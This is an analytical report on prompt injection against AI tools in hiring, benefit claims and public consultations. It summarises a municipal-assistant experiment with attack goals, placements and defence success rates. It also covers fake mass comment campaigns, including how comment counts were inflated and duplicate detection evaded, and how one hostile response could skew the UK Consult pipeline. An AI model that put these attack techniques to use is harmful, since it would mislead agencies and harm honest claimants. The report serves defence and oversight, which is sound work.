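Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone get a job, because they had no record of hiring outcomes and didn't want to harm applicants or interfere with live systems. One of them, Neil Gong, told Kingery that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study has no data on this. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested nine ways of hiding text in invented CVs in a laboratory, counting an attack as successful only if it changed the screening outcome. Even with a full set of filters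 in place, 16.7% of the attacks succeeded.

Not everyone who sends a CV with hidden text knows that it's there. Tianlong Chen, another of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used a template that already contained it. A claimant who downloads a letter template could also submit hidden text unknowingly, so an agency would need to consider this before acting against them.

In July 2025, hidden prompts were also found in academic preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. Zhang and colleagues cite this as one of the few earlier incidents outside the laboratory and describe it as an attempt to manipulate reviews. Like a claimant, a preprint's author could suspect that the person judging the work would paste it into a chatbot. But a hidden prompt is evidence only of what its author hoped for. Measuring its effect would require knowing whether the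 reviewer used AI and comparing the review with one of the same paper without the prompt.

### Benefit claims, immigration files and public comments

None of these cases involves a benefit claim, an immigration file, a tax appeal, a petition to an agency, or a public comment. People have filed fake public comments in large numbers, but a fake comment doesn't have to contain instructions for an AI.

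The closest discussions of government files are about risks. Chen told Kingery that similar attacks could happen in areas such as visa applications. Bush and Gray make a more detailed argument about the US Patent and Trademark Office. The office charges applicants extra unless they submit the main text of an application as a Word file, and its examiners use AI to search that text. A competitor can also place documents in an applicant's file, and could hide an instruction in one of them. Bush and Gray give no example of anyone doing so.

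The lack of known cases is weak evidence that government files are free of hidden text, partly because a filter that looks for commands can miss most of it. Zhang and colleagues tested two such filters on 10,000 of their CVs, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found 5 and PromptArmor found 7, largely because most of the hidden text consisted of keywords rather than commands.

Successful attempts are also hard to detect. CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026), guidance from the council that oversees Brazil's courts, warns that a summary can look impartial even when a hidden instruction has contaminated it. A claimant who benefits from such a summary has no reason to complain, and the agency doesn't know that anything went wrong.

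Court filings are easier to check than benefit files because the other side has a reason to examine them and they are often public. Koebler's publication, 404 Media, downloaded Elliott's filings from the court's website and found the hidden text for itself. Benefit files are confidential and usually have no opposing party to read them.

Hidden instructions may also be rare in government files, because many agencies have only just started using AI to summarize documents, some of their post arrives on paper, and a claimant who gets caught could lose money she lives on. A job applicant who tries it on one employer among many risks much less. If instructions were as common in claims as in the CVs, an agency that receives 100,000 PDFs a year would get about 70 that contain one, but the real number could be very different.

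Zhang and colleagues estimate that running the simpler detector on all of their nearly 200,000 CVs takes about 75 hours and costs $20. An agency could cheaply run a similar check for hidden instructions on the electronic files it already holds, if it kept the original PDFs as well as the extracted text.

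## A test of attacks on an AI assistant for benefit claims

Court rulings and CVs show that people try to steer AI systems, but not how often they succeed. For benefit claims, the most direct evidence is an experiment by Cisneros-González and colleagues at Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain. They built an assistant like one a town hall might use, gave it manipulated case files on 6 August 2026, and counted how often its output changed in the way the attacker wanted.

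### How the test worked

The assistant handles applications to three real municipal aid schemes: a housing allowance for young people, a grant that helps small businesses go digital, and emergency social aid. Each scheme has three to six eligibility criteria. For each file, the assistant writes a summary, extracts the main facts, decides where to send the file, and fills in a checklist of requirements with a proposal on eligibility. The case files were artificial, and no caseworker took part.

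Each attack started from a file that didn't qualify, so that a success would show. The researchers then added text with one of six goals:

- obtain an unwarranted eligibility proposal
- have unmet requirements marked as met
- falsify the summary
- send the file to the wrong place
- reveal the office's internal decision rules
- insert fraudulent payment or contact details

They tried each goal in five places (the application's free text, the form's fields, the body of an attachment, a table cell, and hidden text or metadata) and in five styles, which makes 150 attacks. They tested each attack on four models under five defence conditions, for a total of 3,000 runs. They did another 1,000 runs with honest files to see whether the defences damaged ordinary work.

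The four models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small. All are lightweight, and a municipality with a small budget might well choose them, but they are not the best available.

To score the results, the researchers wrote a non-AI program that applies each scheme's rules to the official fields to find the correct answer. The attacks never changed those fields, so the correct answer stayed the same. The program caught outputs that clearly differed from that answer, and an AI judge looked for subtler signs that an attack had succeeded, such as a false claim in different words.

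The researchers tested two candidate judges against human verdicts on 300 outputs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on whether an attack had succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.75 against the human consensus and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.29, so the researchers used only the OpenAI model as the judge.

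### Marking, delimiting and guardrails

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, a Microsoft paper by Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), introduced text marking, also called datamarking. Software replaces the spaces in a document with an unusual character, so that "my rent is 650" becomes "my^rent^is^650". This marks the text as coming from outside at every word. The prompt instructs the model to read marked text but not to follow any instructions in it.

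Delimiting puts a marker only where the outside text begins and ends. It is easier to defeat, because an attacker who knows the marker can type it into the document and make the text after it look like the agency's own. The municipal version also includes instructions to the model about which parts of the prompt take priority. It was inspired by *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), but the Spanish researchers did not use that system's specially trained model or its software for stripping out fake markers.

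A guardrail works before the main model reads the text and can remove a passage that looks like a command. The guardrail in this test was a simple set of rules, not an AI model.

The researchers tested each defence alone, then all three together. For comparison, they ran the assistant with an ordinary prompt that didn't mention injected instructions.

### Which attacks worked

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Each figure for a single goal comes from 100 runs, and each figure in the last row from 200.

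| | No defence | Marking | Delimiting | Guardrail | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38% | 33% | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| Insert false payment or contact details | 26% | 13% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| Reveal internal decision rules | 17% | 13% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Falsify the summary | 8% | 3% | 6% | 8% | 5% |
| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Obtain an eligibility proposal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
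| All attacks | 15.8% | 11.5% | 10.8% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Honest files handled correctly | 80.5% | 59.0% | 78.0% | 80.5% | 59.0% |

The guardrail accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. Misrouting attacks relied on an order, such as one to treat the claim as a duplicate, which a simple rule can recognize. The defences hardly reduced the two kinds of falsification, which made up 14 of the 95 successes without a defence and 12 of the 14 with all three. An agency that looked only at the overall success rate, which fell from 15.8% to 2.3%, might not notice that almost all the remaining successes involved false information.

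Attacks meant to make the assistant propose that the claimant was eligible, probably the goal most claimants would choose, almost never worked. But this result is less reliable than it looks. The judge disagreed with the human consensus on 32% of the sampled attacks of this kind, although the researchers had deliberately included many borderline cases in the sample.

Success also varied by model and by where the attacker put the text. These figures combine all five defence conditions, so they understate the risk to an undefended system:

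| | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Most resistant model | 1.9% |
| Least resistant model | 15.1% |
| Visible free text | 12.5% |
| Body of an attachment | 11.5% |
| Hidden text and metadata | 4.7% |

The other two models scored 8.3% and 11.5%. The researchers don't say which model had which score, so an agency can't use the result to choose one.

The low figure for hidden text is surprising, given how much attention white text gets. The researchers suggest that the models attend mainly to the readable body of a submission. Another possible reason is that the test used no real PDFs. The model received each attachment as a structured record that listed hidden text separately from the body. Thienpreecha and Subramanian point out that hidden and visible text usually look alike once software converts a real PDF to plain text. Hidden text might then work about as well as visible text. The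 success rate also doesn't account for the caseworker, who is more likely to notice a visible attack.

### The cost to honest applicants

Without any defence, the assistant handled 80.5% of honest files correctly. Marking, alone or in the combination, reduced this to 59.0%. Delimiting reduced it by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance, and the guardrail did not reduce it.

Under this measure, a file counts as correct only if the eligibility proposal, every criterion and every entry in the document checklist are right, so small losses in accuracy add up. If a file had ten such entries and errors were independent, a fall in accuracy from about 98% to 95% per entry would explain the whole drop. The measure doesn't cover the summary, so a file could still count as correct if the guardrail removed an honest request from someone's letter.

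Hines and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from marking in tests of GPT-3.5, an older model, on four standard sets of questions. Those tests mostly asked for one answer at a time, such as whether a film review was positive, which is much easier than completing a checklist without a mistake. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google, found that marking works mainly by disrupting how the model splits an injected command into tokens, while mostly preserving the quality of summaries. Marking presumably disrupts honest text too, including the dates and amounts that decide a benefit claim. How much a defence harms ordinary work may also depend on the model. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, adding warnings to the instructions was the most effective single defence, but its effect on ordinary work varied.

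On these figures, an agency would do better with the guardrail alone than with all three defences. Adding the other two stops 3 more attacks in every 100 but causes errors in 21.5 more honest files in every 100. If both errors matter equally, the extra defences are justified only if attacks outnumber honest files by about seven to one. If attacks are instead as common as hidden instructions were in the CVs, or about 70 in 100,000 files, the extra defences would stop about two more attacks per 100,000 files and cause errors in more than 21,000 additional honest ones. A fraudulent payment is worse than a wrong tick on a checklist, but it is hardly ten thousand times worse, so the extra defences would not be justified at that rate of attack.

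The researchers didn't test the guardrail with delimiting but without marking. That combination might have kept most of the protection at little cost.

### The harm scale

The judge also scored each successful attack from 0 to 4 for the harm it would do if the caseworker acted on the output. Level 1 is a procedural error with no direct material consequence, level 2 is a loss of money or trust, and level 3 is a benefit wrongly granted or denied. Level 4 covers fraudulent payment or contact details and leaked internal rules.

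Misrouting succeeded most often and had the lowest average harm, 1.0. Eligibility attacks averaged 3.0, while false payment details and leaked rules both averaged 4.0. Cisneros-González and colleagues conclude that success and harm are "decoupled" and that agencies should prioritize protecting payment details and internal rules.

This result follows largely from how the researchers built the scale. Its definitions put wrong routing at level 1 and both false payment details and leaked rules at level 4, so the judge had little left to decide. The ranking reflects the researchers' priorities, some of which are debatable. Leaked rules do little damage if the criteria are already public, but they do more if they include checks for fraud. A misrouted application for emergency aid could leave a family without money for weeks, which is much worse than a procedural error.

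The advice about payment details still makes sense, because whoever changes them can take the money. Few applicants would want to misroute their own claim, so a misrouting attack is more likely to come from someone else who supplies a document.

### The provenance gap

Cisneros-González and colleagues attribute the persistent falsification rates to what they call a provenance gap. Marking shows the model which text came from outside, and a guardrail removes text that looks like an order. Neither defense checks whether the income in the summary came from the authoritative field or from an attachment.

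The researchers read the successful attacks on summaries and found that most had replaced an official figure, such as declared income, with a plausible one that met the rules. Attacks that openly told the model to alter the record usually failed, or the summary reported the discrepancy. This fits the explanation well. In the abstract, the researchers write that the results reveal the gap, but in the discussion they treat it as a hypothesis, which is all the numbers can support.

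Attempts to falsify summaries succeeded in 8 of 100 runs without a defence and 8 of 100 with the guardrail. The 95% confidence interval for each figure runs from 4.1% to 15.0%, so a guardrail that halved the true rate could have produced this result. The intervals may also be too narrow, because each set of 100 runs consists of 25 attacks, each tried on four models.

The judge is a bigger problem. The researchers found that it tended to over-count falsified summaries, and that a minority of the summaries it counted as successful attacks reported the record faithfully. If it wrongly flags a similar proportion of summaries in every condition, the measured rate can't fall below that proportion, however well a defence works. The judge was also less reliable on the two goals that seemed unaffected by the defences. Its agreement with the human verdicts was 0.72 for falsified summaries and 0.52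 for falsified requirements, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 for misrouting, leaked rules and payment details.

A better guardrail might stop more attacks than a simple set of rules, but probably not those that use false figures. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector trained to spot injected instructions. The training cut the share of passages it caught that merely state a false fact from 14.3% to 0.7%. Trained detectors can also miss polite orders. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three of them gave a harmless-sounding instruction inside a document a score of 0.07 or less, where 1 means a certain attack. An order to file a claim as a duplicate sounds harmless too, so replacing the simple rules with one of these detectors could let more misrouting through.

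The attacks came from a fixed list, and nobody rewrote one after it failed, so a persistent attacker could probably get past the guardrail more than 2% of the time. Real files can also be much longer than test files. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested a small model trained to resist injection. Attacks on it had succeeded close to 0% of the time in earlier tests with short texts, but when they gave it long research papers to review, one standard attack succeeded every time.

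The best argument for the provenance gap, which doesn't depend on the experiment, is that no filter that reads only the attachment can tell a false income from a true one, as with the employer's letter in the housing-aid file. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI that examines seized devices in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*. They also cite an experiment in which planted comments claiming that code had already been audited did not significantly change the verdicts of eight AI reviewers. A model therefore won't necessarily believe a false claim that a filter can't detect.

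### Tests on other models

No one appears to have published a replication of the municipal test, but a larger experiment at Amazon comes close. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 cases in which AI agents handle tasks such as refund disputes. Each request specifies which record settles the question, much as an authoritative field does. In one case, the order record allows a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence states $1,074.99. The researchers tried to get the same wrong result in several ways, including a direct order and a false statement about the facts.

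The test covered five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, which are larger than the municipal ones but no longer the best available. Without a defence, direct orders succeeded 15.0% of the time and false statements of fact 18.6%. A defence that finds and removes injected text reduced the success rate of orders to 2.4%, but that of false statements only to 12.1%. Marking where the outside text begins and ends lowered the overall success rate only from 17.0% to 15.6%.

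This test is better evidence for the provenance gap than the municipal test because it includes over a thousand different attacks. It also suggests that the gap is narrower than the municipal figures imply, because removing injected text cut the success of false statements by about a third. The municipal test was too small to detect a change of that size.

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) found a wider difference in industrial documents such as supplier quotes and customs papers. Claude Sonnet never obeyed an order to override its instructions, but attempts to falsify information succeeded 45% of the time. That figure is not an estimate of a claimant's chance of success, because half of the trials put the attack in the prompt, where a claimant can't write, and the researchers tested no defences. Some of the falsification attacks also told the model to change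 a value, so they were partly instructions.

*Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) reports a related pattern in a model that can return only a choice or a score. Injected commands steered 1.8% of the model's decisions, but persuasive comments that added no facts overturned about a third of its correct ones.

The strongest models are much harder to command. According to The Decoder, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded only 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 on a test by the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks inside a document still work better against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 than attacks typed into the chat. But such tests consist mostly of planted instructions, as Zhang, Bertran and colleagues point out, so a good score doesn't show what a model does with a false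 payslip.

An agency can test its own assistant fairly cheaply because Cisneros-González and colleagues have released their test materials. It could add real PDFs, more false figures and the model it uses. It would also need human reviewers to check the disputed summaries, since the AI judge was least reliable on the attacks that matter most here. To learn how many successful attacks would lead to a wrong decision, the agency would have to include caseworkers in the test, since they may trust a tidy summary too much or catch the error when they open the form.

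## Fake and mass-produced public comments

The attacks in the benefit-claim test relied on text in a single file. Someone who wants to influence a public consultation can instead send thousands of comments, none of which contains an instruction to an AI. Even if the assistant labels every comment correctly, its totals will then show opposition or support that doesn't exist.

Sending comments in bulk can be honest. Advocacy groups have long written letters for their supporters to sign. Bloomberg, as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026), calls form letters "neither unusual nor improper" if the people named on them signed them. A falsely attributed comment is dishonest because it uses the name of someone who did not write or approve it. Other fake comments use invented names, so there is no real person to complain.

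### From a list of names to a false total

A comment campaign first needs names, preferably real ones with addresses. Some marketing companies collect them by offering people free gifts online. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, accused such companies of "co-opting" people's identities and "fabricating responses" (WBFO, 2021). Advocacy firms also keep databases of people to contact.

A campaign can easily produce many copies of one letter, but the copies are easy to spot. In June 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 255,000 comments about flavoured vaping products within four days, and they followed four templates, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Spam flavor* (2018). Schneier (2021) warned that AI would make it possible to generate genuine-seeming comments at scale. A language model can now turn one argument into thousands of letters that differ in length, tone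 and personal detail.

Software can file the comments by repeatedly filling in a web form or sending emails. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* reports that the FDA's technical staff traced the 2018 comments to four internet addresses, though a more careful sender would have used many more.

Until September 2026, the comment form on regulations.gov asked how many people an attached file represented and added the answer to the docket's total, so people could inflate the count without writing anything. *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (Haddad and Marcum, 2026) describes entering 999,999 on a land-management docket, which raised its count from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited about 500,000 comments on a proposed federal grants rule, but the real number was closer to 165,000.

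GSA, which runs Regulations.gov, has since removed the question but not corrected the old totals, according to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026). A maintenance order for a single aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that someone inflated that number, but they can't think of another explanation.

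To look like the work of many people, the comments also have to get past duplicate detection. A simple method breaks each comment into overlapping runs of three words. For two comments with sets of runs *A* and *B*, it divides the number of runs they share by the number of different runs in both together:

*J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

"The fee on gas heaters will hurt families like mine" and "The fee on gas heaters will hurt families in Riverside" each contain eight three-word runs. They share six of the ten distinct runs, so their similarity score is 0.6, and software that groups everything above 0.5 would treat them as copies. "I can't afford an electric furnace when my old one dies" makes a similar objection but scores 0 against both. An AI that rewrites the letter for each sender therefore defeats this method. Software can compare meanings instead, but then comments from thousands of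 people who independently worry about cost also look like copies.

A British consultation on vaping in October 2023 shows how much fake responses can distort measured public support. The health department concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026). Nearly all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the plans, according to a press report quoted in Black's *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (2026). If all the genuine respondents answered that question, counting the fakes would have cut support to about 19%. The department excluded the fakes, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

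Headlines attributed most responses to the smoking bill consultation to AI, but those responses all consisted only of multiple-choice answers, which a simple script could have sent. The study behind the headlines, by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, relied on the department's classification and could not verify it or identify the sender. Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'*, reports that the researchers believe this was the first large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation. The FDA comments from five years earlier look like a counterexample, although that bot argued against vaping.

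### The net neutrality docket

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received about 22 million comments. New York Attorney General Letitia James's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

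About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repeal. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), they came from lead generators (companies that collect people's details for marketing), which major broadband companies had paid more than $4 million in total. One comment carried the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* reprints his story from the opening of the attorney general's report.

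Another 9.3 million or so supported keeping the rules. The attorney general's report attributes most of these to a 19-year-old college student, who used software to file more than 7.7 million comments under invented names.

The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. They did not find that the companies had broken New York law, but wrote that their conduct "raises serious concerns", Law&Crime reported. In 2023, New York fined more of the firms behind the comments. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) criticized the fines as far too lenient.

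The fake comments probably didn't decide the outcome, because the two sides' fakes nearly cancelled out and the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal, which the commission then approved. But they outnumbered the real comments, of which there were about four million, by more than four to one. The scheme didn't require generative AI, and Schneier thinks investigators detected it because it was relatively crude.

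### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7 to 5 against two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items get fewer than ten comments.

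GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not tell the newspaper who paid for the campaign.

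One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several emails came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff asked 172 of the people named on the emails whether they knew about them. Only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

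Three of the five people who replied denied sending the message, so some of the emails were probably falsely attributed, but the replies don't establish how many. Even if the five were a random sample, their answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because people whose names had been misused had more reason to reply. If everyone who didn't reply had really sent the message, the share would be 3 in 172, or about 350 of 20,000 emails. The district called the result inconclusive.

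Nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails either. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, confirmed to Takemura that the company offers AI tools for personalizing messages but denied using them in this campaign. A Sierra Club adviser said he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. The district's staff examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspicious, but did not conclude that AI had generated them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

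The effect on the vote is just as uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. Klink said that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but this was in a sponsored article, where he had reason to exaggerate. By his count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. The US attorney in Los Angeles had threatened a legal challenge, and many speakers at the meeting worried about cost. Board members could have voted no for any of these reasons, even without the emails.

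### The Bay Area, North Carolina and elsewhere

Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received emails asking for more economic studies before they enforced similar rules. The Common Sense Coalition, a group organized by the business-backed Bay Area Council, sent them through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. A watchdog group obtained 85 of the emails through a records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten went out without the named sender's consent, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign*.

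In spring 2026, the regulator's staff recommended delaying the water-heater rule by a year. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of that year, while the council was campaigning against the rules. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for. Eighty-five emails can look like a real local movement to a board that rarely hears from residents, though they would hardly be noticed in a large federal docket.

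In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders hadn't sent them. CiviClick had also produced those emails. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several American communities receiving large numbers of apparently fake comments against renewable energy.

Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments supporting a proposed 2026 federal rule on 401(k) plans, the main American workplace retirement accounts, and found that they used five templates and that some carried the names of dead people. Its reporters contacted dozens of the people named, and in five cases people denied that they or their relatives had commented. None of the investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organizations the reporters asked said they knew who was behind the campaign.

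Twenty-two California officials have asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the South Coast and Bay Area campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. No formal investigation of the South Coast emails had begun by mid-March 2026. As of early December, no prosecutor appears to have announced an investigation or charges in either case.

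### What an AI reader would have missed

There is no public evidence that an agency used AI to read the comments in any of these cases. The British bots answered multiple-choice questions, and ordinary software can count those answers. The California emails went to board members and staff. These cases show that people will manufacture comments and that some officials notice, but they do not show how an AI summary would have changed the result.

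A tool that only labels comments would probably have made the South Coast emails harder to question. It would have correctly marked the email to Nastri as opposing the rule and added it to the total, leaving out the strange thank-you. A tool that lists themes would have put cost near the top and reported that thousands of comments raised it. If the agency's software passes only the text to the model, the model also can't detect that comments under several names came from one address.

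But the same agency could use software to look for those signs. In the vaping consultation, all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, a pattern that is obvious in a spreadsheet but that someone reading one response at a time would miss. Sender addresses, arrival times and answer patterns are often better evidence than the wording, because a campaign can now vary its wording almost for free.

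An unusually large number of comments is a weaker sign of fraud than it used to be. South Coast staff were suspicious partly because 20,000 emails was far more than normal. But Marcum and Paine found that very large federal dockets are becoming more common, and a controversial rule can attract many genuine comments, so a federal agency can't treat a large response as a sign of fraud.

### Checking that commenters are real

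An agency could require people to prove who they are before they comment. South Coast is considering a secure portal and a system that requires human verification. A test that only checks for a human would stop simple bots, but not a person filing under someone else's name. Requiring an identity document would prevent most of this impersonation but burden commenters much more. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to online commenting, told Planning Magazine that fear of data leaks can discourage people from taking part. She suggests asking for something small, such as a ZIP code. A ZIP code protects privacy better but does little against a lead generator that already has people's addresses.

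Agencies could also make organizations answer for the comments they collect. A reader who replied to Haddad and Marcum had audited attachments filed between 2005 and 2020 as representing more than 99 comments. He found that only groups that weren't legitimate organizations inflated their numbers, since real ones don't want agencies to catch them lying. He would let groups upload their members' comments in bulk if they supplied a tax number. Without bulk uploads, he expects groups to send their supporters to the website one by one, which makes more work for everyone. The proposal would give officials someone to question about a suspicious batch, but a campaign could still hide its sponsor by filing comments separately.

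An agency can check directly whether people approved the comments submitted in their names by contacting a sample of them. But at South Coast's reply rate, it would have to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 answers, and those who answered might differ from those who didn't. Requiring the named person to confirm each comment by email when it arrives would help. This costs little, but some honest commenters would miss the email, and someone who submits a fake comment using an email address they control could confirm it themselves.

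Grouping similar texts takes the fewest resources of these defences and requires nothing from the public. In *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) used a language model to label the position of about 51,000 comments on the federal grants proposal and separately grouped near-identical texts. They found 210 form-letter campaigns, accounting for about 8,400 comments. Of all comments, 94% opposed the rule and 6% supported it, but about 2,500 of the roughly 2,900 supportive comments came from a single campaign.

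If an agency counted that campaign and each of the others as one comment, support would fall from 6% to about 1%. This would be reasonable for listing distinct arguments but unfair as a measure of opinion, because 2,500 real people may have signed the letter. An agency that groups comments should therefore report both the number of texts and the number of people behind each, and keep the originals.

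Marcum and Haddad, who oppose the rule, describe the opposition to it as "overwhelmingly grassroots rather than orchestrated", largely because most opponents did not send form letters. That evidence is weaker now that AI can write a different letter for every sender. Scientific societies had also given people online tools to help them write their comments. The opponents may well all be real people, but varied wording alone is not enough to show that they are.

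### AI help for ordinary commenters

Those societies were doing something useful. A trade association can pay lawyers to explain what is wrong with a proposed rule, but a tenant or a shopkeeper usually can't. AI can help such people understand a 400-page proposal, find the part that affects them and put their objection in terms that officials recognize. Hickler similarly argues that online commenting lets people with caring responsibilities, disabilities or shift work take part. If someone drafts a comment with AI, reads it and agrees with it, it is still that person's comment.

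Officials have used the effort of commenting as a rough sign of how much people care. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, worries about what happens when commenting takes no effort, and asks how he can now know "what really matters to the public". Planning Magazine describes a British service that uses AI to object to housing projects and automatically sends a resident's comment to every project under review. The service doesn't steal anyone's name, but a planning officer can no longer assume that an objector has looked at the plans.

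In February 2026, California State Senator Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 to make clear that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's open-meeting and public-records laws. According to Planning Magazine, the bill would let agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. If agencies applied that to everything an AI helped to write, they would reject comments from real people, such as a tenant who used AI to help write a letter, along with those from bots. They would also have trouble telling which comments involved AI, and would still accept a comment that a consultant wrote without AI and filed under a stranger's name. Agencies would do better to check whether the named person approved a comment than who or what drafted it.

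Submissions written with AI help can still burden the officials who read them. In April 2026, Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email after receiving AI-written material that was sometimes wrong or irrelevant. One official wrote that appeals could be so long that "you are at risk of missing something", according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). People must now appeal by post or through a web form with a word limit.

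Staff doubted that the form would keep AI text out, since anyone can paste it in, but thought it would make the argument easier to find. One staff member wanted to encourage people to use the form without removing the other ways of appealing, because of the office's duties under equality law. A word limit seems a fair compromise for public comments too, if people can attach evidence and agencies make exceptions for those who struggle with the form. The limit applies equally to every comment, whoever drafted it, and leaves officials less to read.

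## How one comment can distort an AI summary of many

A campaign needs thousands of comments to change a total, but a single comment can distort a summary if the model reads it in the same prompt as other people's, because an instruction in it may change how the model treats the rest. How far the effect spreads depends on how the agency's software divides up the work. Britain's Consult tool is a good case to study because the government has published its design and code.

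### How Consult turns responses into themes

DSIT's record describes a chain of prompts to the language model. After adding some background to the consultation question, the software has the model do five things:

1. Label each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
2. Draw up themes from batches of responses, grouped by those labels.
3. Merge the themes from all the batches and remove duplicates.
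4. Reword the themes so that they don't take a side.
5. Match each response to the themes it mentions, and give a reason.

In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, step 2 might produce "adverts should go because they harm children", which step 4 would turn into something like "effect on children". Before step 5, the policy team reviews the list and can add, edit or remove themes, according to Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Ordinary software then counts the matches and shows the totals on a dashboard, where officials can also open the original responses.

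The details vary between versions. The *API reference* for ThemeFinder, the software package that does this work, omits step 1 and adds a final step that picks out responses containing specific examples, data or detailed reasoning. On the package's download page, *ThemeFinder*, the developers still list the agreement labels and don't recommend the package for "critical use cases yet". The government is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

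### One hostile response among 2,000

The following example is hypothetical and based on an analysis of Consult's published design. It does not demonstrate a flaw in Consult, and nobody appears to have published a test of such an attack on the tool.

Suppose 2,000 people answer a consultation question, and one answer contains an embedded instruction. The agency uses the package's default batch sizes and keeps the labelling step from DSIT's record. Each batch produces 12 themes.

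| Step | Contents of one prompt | Prompts needed | Direct reach of the hostile response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement label | One response | 2,000 | Its own label |
| Drawing up themes | 50 responses | 40 | The themes from those 50 |
| Merging themes | Up to 75 themes | 7 in the first round | None, unless a theme carries its wording |
| Neutral rewording | The whole merged list | 1 | None, unless a theme carries its wording |
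| Matching | 20 responses and the full list of themes | 100 | The matches for those 20 |

At the labelling step, the hostile response can change one label in 2,000, or 0.05%, if the model sees each response separately, which DSIT's record implies but doesn't quite establish. The writer could have done the same by lying about his opinion. If the software sent responses in groups of 20, as it does for matching, the instruction could affect 20 labels, or 1%.

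Drawing up themes is riskier because 50 responses share a prompt. An instruction in one of them could lead the model to leave out a theme or invent one. The other 39 batches are unaffected, so a common objection such as cost would still reach the list of themes. But a point that only one person made would be lost if that person's response was in the same batch as the hostile one. If the batches are random, the chance of this is only about 2.5%. By default, however, the package batches responses in the order it receives them, so people who respond at about the same time may end up in the same batch.

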